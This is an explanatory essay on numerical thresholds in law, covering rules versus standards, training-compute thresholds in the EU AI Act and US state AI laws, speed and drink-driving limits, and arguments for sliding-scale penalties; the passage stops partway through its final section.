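# Numerical thresholds in law and AI regulation: predictability, proof and fit with risk

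## What a numerical threshold is, and which ones apply to AI

A numerical threshold is a legal rule under which a duty or a penalty begins when a measured quantity passes a stated number. Lawyers also call it a cutoff or a bright line. Under American federal drug law, for example, someone who sells 501 grams of powder cocaine faces at least five years in prison, with a few exceptions. For 499 grams there is no minimum, and the judge may choose any sentence up to twenty years.

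Every rule of this kind has three parts: the quantity measured, the number chosen and the consequence that follows. For cocaine, the quantity is the weight of the whole mixture, including whatever the dealer has cut the drug with, the number is 500 grams, and the consequence is the five-year minimum sentence. A heavily diluted 501 grams therefore brings a harsher minimum than a pure 499. A critic can object to any one of these parts without objecting to the others. Congress could, for instance, weigh only the pure drug, double the number, or replace the jump in the minimum with an extra month of prison for every additional hundred grams.

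A numerical threshold is a kind of legal rule. A rule, such as a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, settles what the law requires before people act, while a standard, such as a requirement to drive at a reasonable speed, leaves that to be judged later. Under the standard, a driver who does 60 on a dry, empty road finds out only afterwards, from a police officer or a court, whether that was reasonable. Many laws combine rules and standards.

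The quantity in a rule is usually a proxy, something easier to measure than what legislators care about. They want fewer crashes, so they limit speed, which police can measure with a radar gun. A proxy is over-inclusive if it catches harmless cases and under-inclusive if it misses harmful ones. A 55 mph limit is both, because it prohibits a careful driver from going 60 on an empty road but allows a driver to go 50 in thick fog.

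An invented example shows how reducing one of the two errors tends to increase the other. Suppose a town has 100 boilers, and 20 of them will burst unless an inspector finds the fault in time. Nobody can tell which 20 without a visit. But big boilers burst more often than small ones, and the size is on the label, so the town inspects every boiler of a certain size or larger. The last two columns of each row show the result if inspections start at the bottom of that row's size range.

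| Boiler size | Dangerous | Safe | Dangerous boilers missed if inspections start here | Safe boilers inspected needlessly if inspections start here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 litres | 1 | 39 | 0 | 80 |
| 100–199 litres | 3 | 22 | 1 | 41 |
| 200–299 litres | 6 | 13 | 4 | 19 |
| 300 litres and over | 10 | 6 | 10 | 6 |

With a cutoff of 300 litres, the inspector makes 16 visits, finds ten dangerous boilers and leaves ten to burst. Lowering the cutoff to 200 litres catches six more but adds 13 needless visits, or about two for each boiler saved. Going down to 100 litres adds about seven needless visits per boiler saved, and the last step, inspecting every boiler, takes 39 visits to save one. The best cutoff depends on how bad a burst boiler is compared with a wasted visit. If one burst does as much damage as five wasted visits, 200 litres gives the least total damage. If it does as much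 as ten, the best of these cutoffs is 100 litres, and at fifty the town should inspect every boiler. That ratio is a judgement about values and costs, and it can't be derived from data on boiler sizes.

Changing the number reduces one kind of error but increases the other. To reduce both, the town needs a better proxy, perhaps one that combines size with pressure or age.

### Training compute

Most laws on advanced AI that set a numerical threshold base it on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is roughly one addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. FLOPS often means operations per second, a measure of a chip's speed. The totals are so large that statutes give them as powers of ten: 10^25 is a one followed by 25 zeros, and 10^26 is ten times as much.

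For a language model, two figures are enough for a decent estimate:

**training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens**

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model. Tokens are the short words or parts of words into which developers split the training text. The 6 is roughly the number of operations that training requires per parameter for each token. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. The training software then works backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about four more. The formula leaves out some smaller computations. It also assumes that every parameter is used for every token, but some models use only a fraction of their parameters at a time, and for those only the active ones count.

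The formula matches a calculation in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). One of the guidelines' worked examples, as reported in PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, is a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens. The Commission's figure is 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, which is the result of 6 × 3.8 billion × 3.3 trillion. Another example uses chip time instead. A model that took 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100 processors used 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, which implies that each chip did about 490 trillion operations a second.

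Now take a model near the legal lines. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

That is nearly four times the European Union's threshold of 10^25 and well under half of the American threshold of 10^26. By the same formula, the model passed the EU threshold after about 4 trillion tokens, roughly a quarter of the way through its training. Meta would have had to train it on about 41 trillion tokens to reach the American one.

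*What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, by Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, estimates that in 2024 the computing alone would have cost a developer about $10 million for a model trained with 10^25 FLOP and $104 million for one trained with 10^26. Clark assumed H100 chips at $2 an hour running at 40% of their top speed, and added 50% for failed runs and bugs. He predicted that the lower threshold would cover more companies than European regulators expected. *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) reports that by June 2025 the research group Epoch AI had counted 33 publicly disclosed models at or above 10^25 FLOP, from 12 developers, and far fewer above 10^26.

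### The AI laws and their numbers

The EU's AI Act uses its numerical threshold as a presumption. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, which gives the amended text as of 27 July 2026, a general-purpose AI model counts as one "with systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities. The Act defines these by comparison with the most advanced models. That test alone is a standard, but in the article's next paragraph the law presumes that a model has such capabilities once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP.

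The presumption is rebuttable, meaning it holds unless the provider shows otherwise. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that its model will cross it. With the notification, the provider may argue that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficient, the classification stands. The Commission can also designate a model that used less compute, based on criteria in an annex to the Act, so a model trained with 9 × 10^24 floating-point operations could still face the heavier duties.

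Those duties are to evaluate the model and test it against deliberate attack, to assess and reduce its risks, to report serious incidents and to protect it from theft and misuse (The Star, *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply*, 2025). The Commission had no power to enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it can inspect models, restrict access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026).

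The EU uses a lower threshold to indicate which models count as general-purpose. The Commission's guidelines set it at 10^23 FLOP for models that can generate language, images or video. The duties for these models are lighter and include having a policy for complying with copyright law. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains the figure as typical for a model with one billion parameters trained on a large dataset. By the formula, such a model would reach the threshold with about 17 trillion tokens of training data. The threshold is only an indication, so a model above it that can do just one narrow task falls outside the rules.

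The American states use their threshold as a definition, and developers cannot argue for an exception. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, defines a frontier model as a foundation model (one trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) whose training took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The count includes later fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model. The law therefore covers a developer whose model took 1.01 × 10^26 operations but not one whose model took 0.99 × 10^26, regardless of how dangerous either model is.

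SB 53 is meant to prevent "catastrophic risk", which the statute also defines with numbers, as death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as an AI system helping someone make a biological weapon. The statute uses training compute as a proxy for this risk. The California Legislature conceded in its findings that the proxy may come to miss cases, since models that are behind the frontier or made by smaller companies could one day pose significant catastrophic risk and might then need further legislation.

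SB 53 has a revenue threshold as well as a compute threshold. Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report when it releases a model, and must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million, counting its affiliates, must also write, publish and follow a safety framework. The developer uses the framework to set its own capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which it would treat a model as a possible source of catastrophe. The compute threshold thus helps determine which developers must test their models for danger, and those tests are supposed to establish what the danger is. The civil penalties, up to $1 million per violation, apply only to developers above the revenue threshold. A company with $400 million in revenue and a model trained with well over 10^26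 operations therefore has duties under the act but is not subject to these penalties.

New York and Illinois copied California's definitions almost word for word but changed the consequences. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended in March 2026, shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours and raises the maximum penalty to $3 million for repeat violations. It also requires large developers to file a disclosure statement with a new state office and pay a share of its costs. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets the same 72-hour deadline, requires a similar filing, and adds a yearly independent audit. Both laws will take effect on 1 January 2027, but Illinois's framework and audit duties will not start until 2028.

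The 10^26 figure is older than any of these statutes. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, required companies to tell the federal government about models above that threshold and share their safety test results. The order set a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the 10^26 figure remains in state law.

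| Law | Number | Duty it triggers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP | Notice to the Commission within two weeks; testing, risk reduction, incident reports and security, unless the provider rebuts the presumption | In force; fines possible since August 2026 |
| California, SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | Transparency report; incident reports within 15 days. Above $500 million revenue: a published safety framework | In force |
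| New York, RAISE Act | More than 10^26 operations | Transparency report; incident reports within 72 hours. Above $500 million revenue: safety framework and disclosure statement | Begins 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | More than 10^26 operations | Transparency report; incident reports within 72 hours. Above $500 million revenue: disclosure statement, safety framework and yearly outside audit | Begins 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 2028 |
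| US Executive Order 14110 | More than 10^26 operations (10^23 for mainly biological data) | Reports to the federal government on the model and its safety tests | Revoked January 2025 |

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three states' laws together as a de facto national standard, because developers of the most advanced models will operate in those states as well as everywhere else. Congress could still undo that standard. In September, Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) described a Senate draft that would override state AI laws and give the federal government power to block unsafe models itself.

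## The case for numbers: people can know the law and courts can prove a breach

Without its figure of 10^25 FLOP, the EU's AI Act would apply its heavier duties to any model with "high-impact capabilities", and each developer would have to judge whether its own model had them. Legislators were adding numbers to vague tests like this one long before they regulated AI, mainly so that people could find out in advance whether they were about to break the law and courts could establish afterwards whether they had.

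### Law that people can follow

John Locke argued in 1689 that governments should rule by "established standing Laws" and not by "extemporary Arbitrary Decrees". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rule of Law* explains that Locke objected to such decrees more because people could not predict them than because they might be harsh.

The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller made the same point in *The Morality of Law* (1964) with a story about a king called Rex, who tries to make law and fails. *Fuller's Ways to Fail to Make Law* (2008) lists the king's eight failures. Rex decides every case ad hoc, keeps the rules secret, legislates retroactively, writes rules that nobody can understand, contradicts himself, demands the impossible, changes the rules so often that people can't adjust, and announces one set of rules but enforces another. Fuller thought that a ruler who failed completely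 in any one of these ways had made no law at all, rather than bad law.

In a 1977 essay, Joseph Raz also held that law must be able to guide the people who live under it, but he did not think this made the law good. He compared this ability to the sharpness of a knife, which helps the knife cut whatever its owner means to cut. H.L.A. Hart had replied to Fuller in similar terms. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hart saw Fuller's eight principles as advice on legislating effectively, and thought they were only as moral as the legislator's aims.

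A driver with a speedometer can follow a speed limit without knowing anything about law or road engineering. But precision doesn't always make a law easier to follow. Fuller warned that false precision can do more damage than honest vagueness, and that legislators are sometimes clearer when they borrow a common-sense standard. For example, "Keep your dog under control" is easier to obey than a table of leash lengths. In the 1940s the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that people are free only if they can predict what the state will do, and he thought general rules laid down in advance would make that possible. By 1973 he doubted that tying judges to written rules made their decisions more predictable, because people often follow a principle better than they can put it into words. If these arguments are right, a number helps most where people have no shared sense of the right answer and can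 measure the quantity themselves.

### Montana without a number

Speed on an open highway fits that description. Montana nevertheless had no daytime speed limit for cars from 1955 until the national 55 mph limit arrived in 1974, and again from 1995, according to KMPT's *Farewell to the Man Who Gave Montana a Speed Limit*. By the end of the 1990s it was the only state without one, Truck News reported in *Montana looks for a quick solution on speed limits*. Drivers had to keep to a "reasonable and proper" speed given the traffic, their brakes, their vehicle's weight, the slope, width and surface of the road, and the view ahead.

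On a Sunday morning in March 1996, a highway patrol officer followed Rudy Stanko's nearly new Camaro for about eight miles at a steady 85 mph and then gave him a ticket, according to the Montana Supreme Court's *State of Montana v. Rudy Stanko* (1998). It was daylight, the road was dry and there was almost no traffic, but the road was narrow, with no shoulders, some hills and curves, and an occasional frost heave. The officer thought 85 mph was too fast but gave no opinion on what speed would have been reasonable. Two juries in turn convicted Stanko.

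When the case reached the state's highest court, the attorney general couldn't name a reasonable speed for that stretch of road either. The court then asked how fast someone could drive a new car in perfect condition on an interstate, on a clear, dry day with light traffic, and be sure of obeying the law. The attorney general answered that it would depend on the place and, in the end, on an officer's discretion. Montana had about 190 officers on the road, and they had no guidelines on the speed at which a violation began.

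The court struck down the speed provision by four votes to three. The majority held that an average driver could not know at what speed driving became a crime. They also objected that the law left the policy question of how fast is too fast to individual police officers, judges and juries, giving them a list of factors but no indication of how to weigh them. The majority added that finding a reasonable speed for that road would require calculating sight and stopping distances, which highway engineers normally do before posting a sign. A week later, in *State v. Leuchtman*, the Montana Supreme Court (1998) reversed another driver's conviction, relying on this decision.

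Other judges could reasonably have decided the case differently. Regnier, dissenting in *State v. Stanko*, set out a different order of questions, in which a court first asks whether the law reaches constitutionally protected conduct and then whether it is reasonably clear as applied to what the defendant did. Courts in other states have generally accepted "reasonable and prudent" speed laws. In 1913 Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes of the US Supreme Court upheld criminal penalties under antitrust law, which is at least as vague, and remarked that people's fate often depends on estimating a matter of degree the way a jury later will. Even the Montana majority left the state's laws against reckless and careless driving in place. KMPT reports that, by some accounts, Stanko was also clocked at 117 and 121 mph within a few months. Drivers at those speeds hardly need a numerical limit to know that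 police might object, so the uncertainty matters more to people driving at 75 or 85.

Montana's attorney general asked for a limit of 75 mph on interstates, Deseret News reported in *Montana's Speed Law Too Vague, Court Says* (1998). Legislators adopted numerical limits the following year but kept the standard. The Montana Code Annotated's *Speed restrictions* sets a daytime limit of 70 mph on ordinary highways, so drivers know the maximum, but it still requires them to go slower when conditions such as fog or ice make 70 unreasonable.

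### Why a rule has to bind when it misfires

If Montana had tried a different compromise, with a limit of 70 and an exception for anyone driving safely at 85, officers and juries would again have had to decide whether 85 was safe for each driver.

Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, gives the example of a minimum driving age of sixteen. The minimum is meant to keep irresponsible drivers off the road, although some fifteen-year-olds are responsible and some adults are not. If police officers could wave on any fifteen-year-old who seemed responsible, they would have to judge each young driver's character, which the age limit was supposed to make unnecessary. In Schauer's terms, a generalization becomes a rule only when it is "entrenched", meaning that officials treat it as a reason to act even when doing so does not serve its purpose. *The Deceptive Nature of Rules* makes the same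 distinction using an instruction to stop at intersections, which is only advice if drivers may ignore it whenever they think it is safe to go on.

Following a rule in this way means accepting some results that everyone can see are wrong. Schauer did not think predictability was enough by itself to justify them. In *Playing by the Rules* (1991), as DeCew (1994) recounts in a review with the same title, Schauer points out that a legal system can be fairly predictable while still letting officials revise its rules. He puts more weight on the mistakes that officials make through bias, ignorance, incompetence or confusion when they are free to use their judgement.

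Suppose a rule gives the wrong answer in 10 cases out of 100. An official who may depart from it corrects 8 of those 10, but also departs from it wrongly in 12 of the other 90, so the total rises from 10 errors to 14. An official who corrects the same 8 but departs wrongly in only 3 of the 90 would reduce the total to 5. The case for binding officials to the rule depends on how good their judgement is, and DeCew expects that readers who worry less about judicial error will remain unconvinced.

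Schauer's other main reason is that rules limit the power of the officials who enforce them. An officer who enforces a 55 mph limit may measure speeds and write tickets, but may not decide what speed is unlawful or who deserves to be excused. An officer with orders to "ensure safe driving" decides both. Legislators may want to keep those decisions for themselves even if the officer would decide well.

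Schauer describes existing legal systems as giving rules presumptive force, meaning that a strong enough reason can still overcome them. For example, a court might excuse someone who drove at 85 to get a bleeding passenger to hospital without excusing everyone who drove at 85 safely.

### When a number is worth its cost

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow 1992) distinguishes a rule from a standard only by whether the law's content is worked out before people act or afterwards, and compares their costs at three stages. A rule costs more to write, because legislators must investigate the problem and settle on an answer. A standard costs more when people try to find out what the law requires of them, because they have to predict what a court will decide. It also costs more to apply, because officials and courts must do the investigating that legislators left undone. Legislators bear the cost of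 writing the law once, but the other costs recur, so the case for a rule is stronger the more often a question comes up.

Suppose a state wants businesses to store solvents far enough from drinking wells. It can commission a study and set a distance in metres, or it can require "a safe distance". Assume that one business in 50 ends up in court. The dollar figures below are also invented.

| | A distance in metres | "A safe distance" |
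|---|---|---|
| Writing the law | $1,600,000 | $100,000 |
| Advice for each business | $100 | $1,100 |
| Each court case | $2,000 | $27,000 |
| Average recurring cost per business | $140 | $1,640 |
| Total for 200 businesses | $1,628,000 | $428,000 |
| Total for 1,000 businesses | $1,740,000 | $1,740,000 |
| Total for 10,000 businesses | $3,000,000 | $16,500,000 |

The rule costs $1.5 million more to write and saves $1,500 per business, so it breaks even at 1,000 businesses:

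**break-even number = extra cost of writing the rule ÷ saving per case**

Under the standard, some businesses will guess rather than pay $1,100 for advice. If half of all businesses guess, and their mistakes cost an average of $3,000 each in polluted wells or wasted land, the saving from a rule rises to $2,450 per business and the break-even point falls from 1,000 businesses to about 610. But a single distance will be wrong for some sites. If that misfit costs an average of $500 per business, the original break-even point rises from 1,000 to 1,500. If it costs more than $1,500, the standard is cheaper however many businesses there are.

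A standard can also become easier to apply with use. Once a court has held that 30 metres was safe in one case, other businesses can rely on the decision, and after enough cases the standard may be nearly as definite as a rule. Kaplow also separates the choice between rules and standards from the choice between simple and complex law. Legislators could set different distances for sand, clay and rock. This would still be a rule, because the distances would be set in advance, and it would fit better than a single distance. Critics who call rules crude are often objecting only to simple rules.

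A rule can suit advanced AI even though it would cover few models. Epoch AI had counted only 33 models at or above 10^25 FLOP by June 2025, far fewer than the thousand cases in the example. But many more developers need to know that the law does not cover them, and a compute threshold gives most of them an answer in minutes. Kaplow's comparison also assumes that legislators investigate before they write the rule. They can skip that step and put a number in a statute with little effort, but a badly chosen number then harms people later.

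### From "under the influence" to 0.08%

The FBI estimated that American police made about a million drink-driving arrests in 2019. Early drink-driving laws set no numerical limit on alcohol. Britain's Road Traffic Act of 1930, for instance, made it an offence to drive while so affected by drink as to be incapable of having proper control of the vehicle. To prove this, prosecutors relied on a police officer who had seen the car swerve or smelled alcohol, and often on a doctor who had asked the driver to walk a straight line. The driver could answer that the road was bad, that tiredness explained the stumbling, or that some people can hold their drink. The jury then had to decide for itself how much impairment broke the law.

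Chemical tests gave courts a measurement, which American states first used as evidence. In 1939 Indiana made a blood alcohol level of 0.15%, or 0.15 grams per 100 millilitres of blood, evidence that a driver was under the influence. A model code that many states copied in the following decades had three bands. The law presumed that a driver was not under the influence at 0.05% or below, and that the driver was at 0.15% or above. Between those levels there was no presumption, and the court weighed the test with the other evidence. A driver with a high reading could still try to persuade the jury that the alcohol had not affected their driving. The EU's threshold for AI models similarly creates a presumption that a provider can argue against.

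Lawmakers then made a blood alcohol reading over the limit an offence in itself. Lawyers call this a per se offence, because the prosecution doesn't have to prove that the driver was impaired or that anyone was in danger. Norway did it in 1936 with a limit of 0.05%, and Britain in 1967 with a limit of 80 milligrams per 100 millilitres, or 0.08%. In 2000 the US Congress passed a law to withhold highway money from states without a per se limit of 0.08%, and by 2004 every state had one.

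Under a numerical alcohol limit, a conviction no longer depends on a police officer's notes about swerving and slurred speech. American officers still record these signs because they need a lawful reason to stop a car and grounds to arrest the driver. But the prosecutor only has to prove that the defendant was driving and that their alcohol level was over the limit, and many states allow a test taken within two or three hours of the driving. Experienced drinkers can no longer defend themselves by arguing that they drive well at 0.10%. The defence challenges the test instead, by asking whether the police maintained the machine, how long they waited before using it and how large the machine's error is.

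Most American states have kept the older offence alongside the numerical limit, so a driver at 0.06% who is weaving across the road can still face a charge of driving under the influence. The prosecutor then has to prove impairment in the old way.

Per se alcohol limits help prosecutors prove a breach more than they help drivers predict one. A drinker has a numerical limit but, unlike a Montana driver with a speedometer, usually can't measure how close he is to it. In *Burg v. Municipal Court* (1983), the defendant argued that California's limit, then 0.10%, was unconstitutionally vague because nobody can feel the moment of crossing it. The California Supreme Court disagreed, holding that anyone who drinks a substantial amount and then drives has fair warning of the risk. That reasoning is persuasive for someone who has had six drinks, but it gives little help to someone who has had two or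 three and wants to know whether another is legal. At most, it suggests that the safest plan is not to drink before driving. A legislature may be happy with that result, but the limit then deters people partly because they can't tell when they will reach it.

### How an arbitrary number can be a reasoned choice

A driver is hardly more impaired at a blood alcohol level of 0.08% than at 0.079%. Critics can make the same kind of objection to nearly any numerical threshold, and Justice Holmes answered it in 1928, in his dissent in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Louisville Gas Co. v. Coleman*.

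Kentucky charged anyone who recorded a mortgage a tax of 20 cents per $100 of debt, but exempted debts due within five years. The gas company had issued $18,805,000 in thirty-year bonds and so owed $37,610 in tax. Five justices held that the exemption violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. They pointed out that of two otherwise identical loans, one for 60 months and one for 59, only the first would be taxed.

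Holmes replied that the law has to distinguish night from day and childhood from maturity, although each shades into the other. Somebody has to fix a point, or judges must pick one out gradually over many decisions. Any such point looks arbitrary by itself, and one a little to either side would do about as well. But because there must be a point and logic can't supply it, Holmes concluded that courts should accept the legislature's choice unless it is "very wide of any reasonable mark". In this case he saw a real difference between large loans in the money market and small, short loans to people who mortgage their homes, and he thought five years was a tolerable place to divide them.

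This argument distinguishes two decisions that critics tend to treat as one, choosing a reasonable range and picking a number within it. Evidence and values can narrow the range. For drink-driving, they might rule out a blood alcohol limit of 0.01%, which would catch people who pose almost no extra danger, and one of 0.20%, which would miss many who are plainly dangerous. Within that range, there may be no reason to prefer one number to its neighbour, but there is a good reason to pick one and tell everybody what it is. A limit of 0.079% would have been as sensible as 0.08%, but that does not make 0.08% a mistake.

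Justice Louis Brandeis pointed out in a separate dissent that the Court had already upheld laws that required fire inspections only for hotels with at least 50 rooms, and washrooms at mines only if at least 20 employees asked for them. The Court later accepted this reasoning. In *Village of Belle Terre v. Boraas* (1974), it quoted Holmes's dissent when it upheld a local limit of two unrelated people per household.

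The majority in the Kentucky case had a point that Holmes did not fully answer. They accepted that the state could charge more tax on longer loans, but rejected a full tax on one side of the line and none on the other. Kentucky could have made the tax proportional to the length of the loan, and then the choice of five years would hardly have mattered. Holmes explained where a line may go once the law needs one, but not why the law needed such a large jump at the line, which is where the objection from proportionality starts.

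### Certainty also helps people who want to do harm

When the law sets a clear limit, cautious people know what they can do without breaking it, and everyone else knows how much harm they can cause without being punished. If a factory may release 100 kilograms of a pollutant a year, its owner has no legal reason to stop at 60.

The usual reply is that legislators should expect this and choose the number accordingly. A limit of 70 mph makes sense if the road is acceptably safe with everyone driving at 70, but not if it is safe only when most people drive at 60. Legislators can also add a standard to the number, as Montana did with its duty to slow down in bad conditions.

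Vague rules also don't reliably deter the right people, because uncertainty can lead some to do too much and others too little. Suppose the factory's owner must keep emissions "reasonable". A careful owner may spend far more to avoid a lawsuit than the pollution would have cost anyone. A bolder owner may work out that a court would probably allow 150 kilograms, and release that much.

The objection is stronger for some kinds of conduct than for others. Driving and manufacturing are useful, and society wants people to do them until the danger outweighs the benefit. Society doesn't benefit when people come as close as possible to committing fraud. A law that allowed sellers to mislead customers by up to 5% would mainly help dishonest sellers, so legislators have good reason to leave the definition of fraud open.

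### Discretion moves to the police and prosecutors

The second objection is that a number takes discretion away from judges and juries but leaves it with officials whom the public can't watch as easily. If nearly every car on a highway is doing 62 in a 55 zone, the officer chooses who gets a ticket. Kerr (2020) notes in *Line-Drawing* that American police make more than 50,000 traffic stops on a typical day, and that a power to stop any car for any reason would let officers target minority drivers. A speed limit that everyone breaks gives them something close to that power. In *Whren v. United States* (1996), the US Supreme Court held that a stop is lawful if the officer has seen a traffic violation, whatever the officer's real motive.

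Prosecutors have a similar choice in drug cases. The five-year minimum for 500 grams of cocaine applies only if the prosecutor charges that quantity. In 2013 Attorney General Eric Holder told federal prosecutors to leave the quantity out of the charges against certain low-level, nonviolent defendants, and in 2017 Attorney General Jeff Sessions reversed the policy. The statute did not change between the two, so the minimum sentence for a defendant with 501 grams who met Holder's criteria depended on the date and on a prosecutor's private decision, whereas a judge choosing the sentence would have had to do so in open court and give reasons.

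Officers therefore still have discretion under a numerical limit, and defenders of numbers should not claim otherwise. But they can claim that a limit protects people who stay within it. Under a 55 mph limit, an officer can let off a driver who is doing 62 but can't treat 50 as speeding. Under Montana's old law, an officer could do both. Where legislators set a limit so low that almost everyone breaks it, however, hardly anyone has that protection, and an officer has nearly as much power as each of the 190 officers had in Montana.

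## The case for law that follows the degree of wrong or danger

Justice Holmes did not explain why Kentucky's full mortgage tax should begin all at once. Kolber (2016) discusses such jumps in *The Bumpiness of Criminal Law*. He thinks the need to draw a line somewhere does not justify them, because legislators can draw a line without making the legal consequences change sharply there.

Kolber, who teaches at Brooklyn Law School, introduced the terms "smooth" and "bumpy" in *Smooth and Bumpy Laws* (2014). He calls a law smooth if a small change in what someone does brings a small change in what happens to them. Under a bumpy law, a small change in what someone does often makes no difference and sometimes makes an enormous one. He compares a smooth law to a dimmer and a bumpy law to an ordinary light switch.

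A flat speeding fine of $100 is bumpy because a driver at the limit pays nothing, while drivers 1 mph and 40 mph over it both pay $100. A fine of $10 for each mile per hour over the limit is smooth, and those two drivers would pay $10 and $400. Both fines start at the same speed limit, so a smooth law can contain a numerical threshold. Income tax usually works this way. If the rate rises from 10% to 20% at $50,000, someone who earns $50,001 pays the higher rate only on the last dollar, which adds ten cents to their tax.

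### Why theories of punishment favour smooth law

There are two leading theories of why the state may punish people. Retributivists hold that offenders deserve punishment in proportion to the seriousness of what they did, which depends largely on how blameworthy they were. Consequentialists hold that punishment is right when it does more good than harm, for example by deterring crime or keeping dangerous people off the streets. Kolber points out that both theories make the right punishment depend on something that comes in degrees. A retributivist has reason to punish one offender slightly more than another if he is slightly more blameworthy, and a consequentialist has reason to do so if he is slightly more dangerous, but neither has an obvious reason to add ten years to his sentence for such a small difference.

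Arkansas can add ten years to the sentence of someone who sells drugs within 1,000 feet of a school. A sale at 1,001 feet adds nothing, and a sale at 100 feet adds no more than one at 900. Kolber suggests that legislators could instead add one day in prison for each foot inside the zone. A sale at the school gate would then add nearly three years, and a sale at 990 feet would add ten days.

He calls the gap between the punishment the best theory recommends and the nearest one the law allows a "rounding error", though in criminal law it can amount to years in prison. These errors should trouble retributivists most, since many of them believe the state must never knowingly punish anyone more than they deserve. A mandatory minimum applies even to the least blameworthy person the statute covers, so on their view it must not exceed what that person deserves. In *Smith v. United States* (1993),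 the defendant had offered to trade a machine gun with a silencer for two ounces of cocaine. The US Supreme Court held that he had "used" the gun in a drug crime, which carried a thirty-year minimum, the same as if he had fired it at a rival dealer.

Consequentialists may have a reason to want jumps in punishment. If people do not notice small increases in a sentence, a few large steps would deter them better than many small ones. Kolber accepts this but treats it as an exception, and whether it is one depends on how offenders think.

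Judges can reduce the jump in punishment at a threshold by choosing a sentence within a range, but a mandatory minimum stops them from doing so for people just over the line. Plea bargaining doesn't solve the problem either. If the law adds to the sentence for dealing within 1,000 feet of a school, a dealer who can prove that he was 1,005 feet away has no reason to accept any of the extra time, and a prosecutor who can prove that he was 995 feet away has no reason to give any of it up.

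Kolber (2021), in *Line Drawing in the Dark*, argues that gradual increases in punishment also limit the harm from misplaced lines. If 100 women line up by height, it is hard to say where the tall ones begin without knowing whether they need to reach a shelf or play professional basketball. Jurors have a similar problem when they decide whether a driver who killed someone was reckless enough for murder or only for manslaughter, because courts generally don't tell them what sentence each verdict carries. They will sometimes put the line in the wrong place. If punishment rises gradually across the line, a small mistake about its position changes the sentence only slightly, but if punishment jumps there, the same mistake can add decades.

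### A sliding scale for cocaine

Under American federal law, the minimum sentence is five years for 500 grams of powder cocaine and ten years for 5 kilograms. The 500th gram therefore adds five years to the minimum, the next 4,499 grams add nothing, and the gram after that adds another five years.

Congress could replace these jumps with a sliding scale in more than one way. It could start the minimum at zero at 500 grams and raise it evenly to ten years at 5 kilograms:

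**minimum sentence in days = 3,650 × (grams − 500) ÷ 4,500**

Each gram would then add about 0.8 of a day. Congress could instead keep both points it has already chosen, with a minimum that rises from zero to five years at 500 grams, and then more slowly to ten years at 5 kilograms. Under either scale, the minimum would stop rising at ten years.

| Weight | Minimum now | Scale from 500 g | Scale from zero |
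|---|---|---|---|
| 100 g | None | None | 1 year |
| 499 g | None | None | 4 days short of 5 years |
| 501 g | 5 years | 1 day | 5 years |
| 2,750 g | 5 years | 5 years | 7½ years |
| 4,999 g | 5 years | 1 day short of 10 years | 10 years |
| 5,001 g | 10 years | 10 years | 10 years |

Both scales treat 499 and 501 grams almost alike, and both distinguish 501 grams from 4,999, which present law does not. But they differ in severity. Someone with 501 grams faces a minimum of one day on one scale and five years on the other. The scale from zero also creates a minimum for small dealers, whom judges can now put on probation. Under the principle that punishment should follow the degree of wrong, Congress should remove the jumps. But the principle doesn't determine how long anyone should spend in prison, and a legislature could use it to make many sentences longer.

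A scale limits the harm from choosing the wrong number. Suppose the right starting point was 550 grams. Under present law, a dealer with 520 grams faces a minimum of five years when he should face none. On the scale that starts at 500 grams, his minimum would be 16 days, and no dealer's minimum would be more than about six weeks too long.

Neither scale makes weight a better proxy for blame, and a scale can make a bad proxy matter more. A courier might earn a few hundred dollars for carrying 4,999 grams of somebody else's drugs. His minimum sentence is now five years, and both scales would roughly double it, although he may be less to blame than the owner of a much smaller amount. Weight may therefore be the wrong quantity for drug dealers, and Kolber says that choosing the right quantity comes before choosing between smooth and bumpy law.

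A jump can also make sense if the number marks a difference in kind. If legislators used weight to separate people who buy drugs for themselves from people who sell them, a single jump would reflect the difference between two offences. That doesn't explain the cocaine minimums, which have two jumps and apply only to people who make or sell the drug or intend to.

### Whether morality has jumps of its own

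Segev (2021), in *Continuity in Morality and Law*, sets out the argument for continuous law. Morality is usually continuous, meaning that a gradual change in one morally important thing brings a gradual change in another. The law should usually track morality, so it should often be continuous too.

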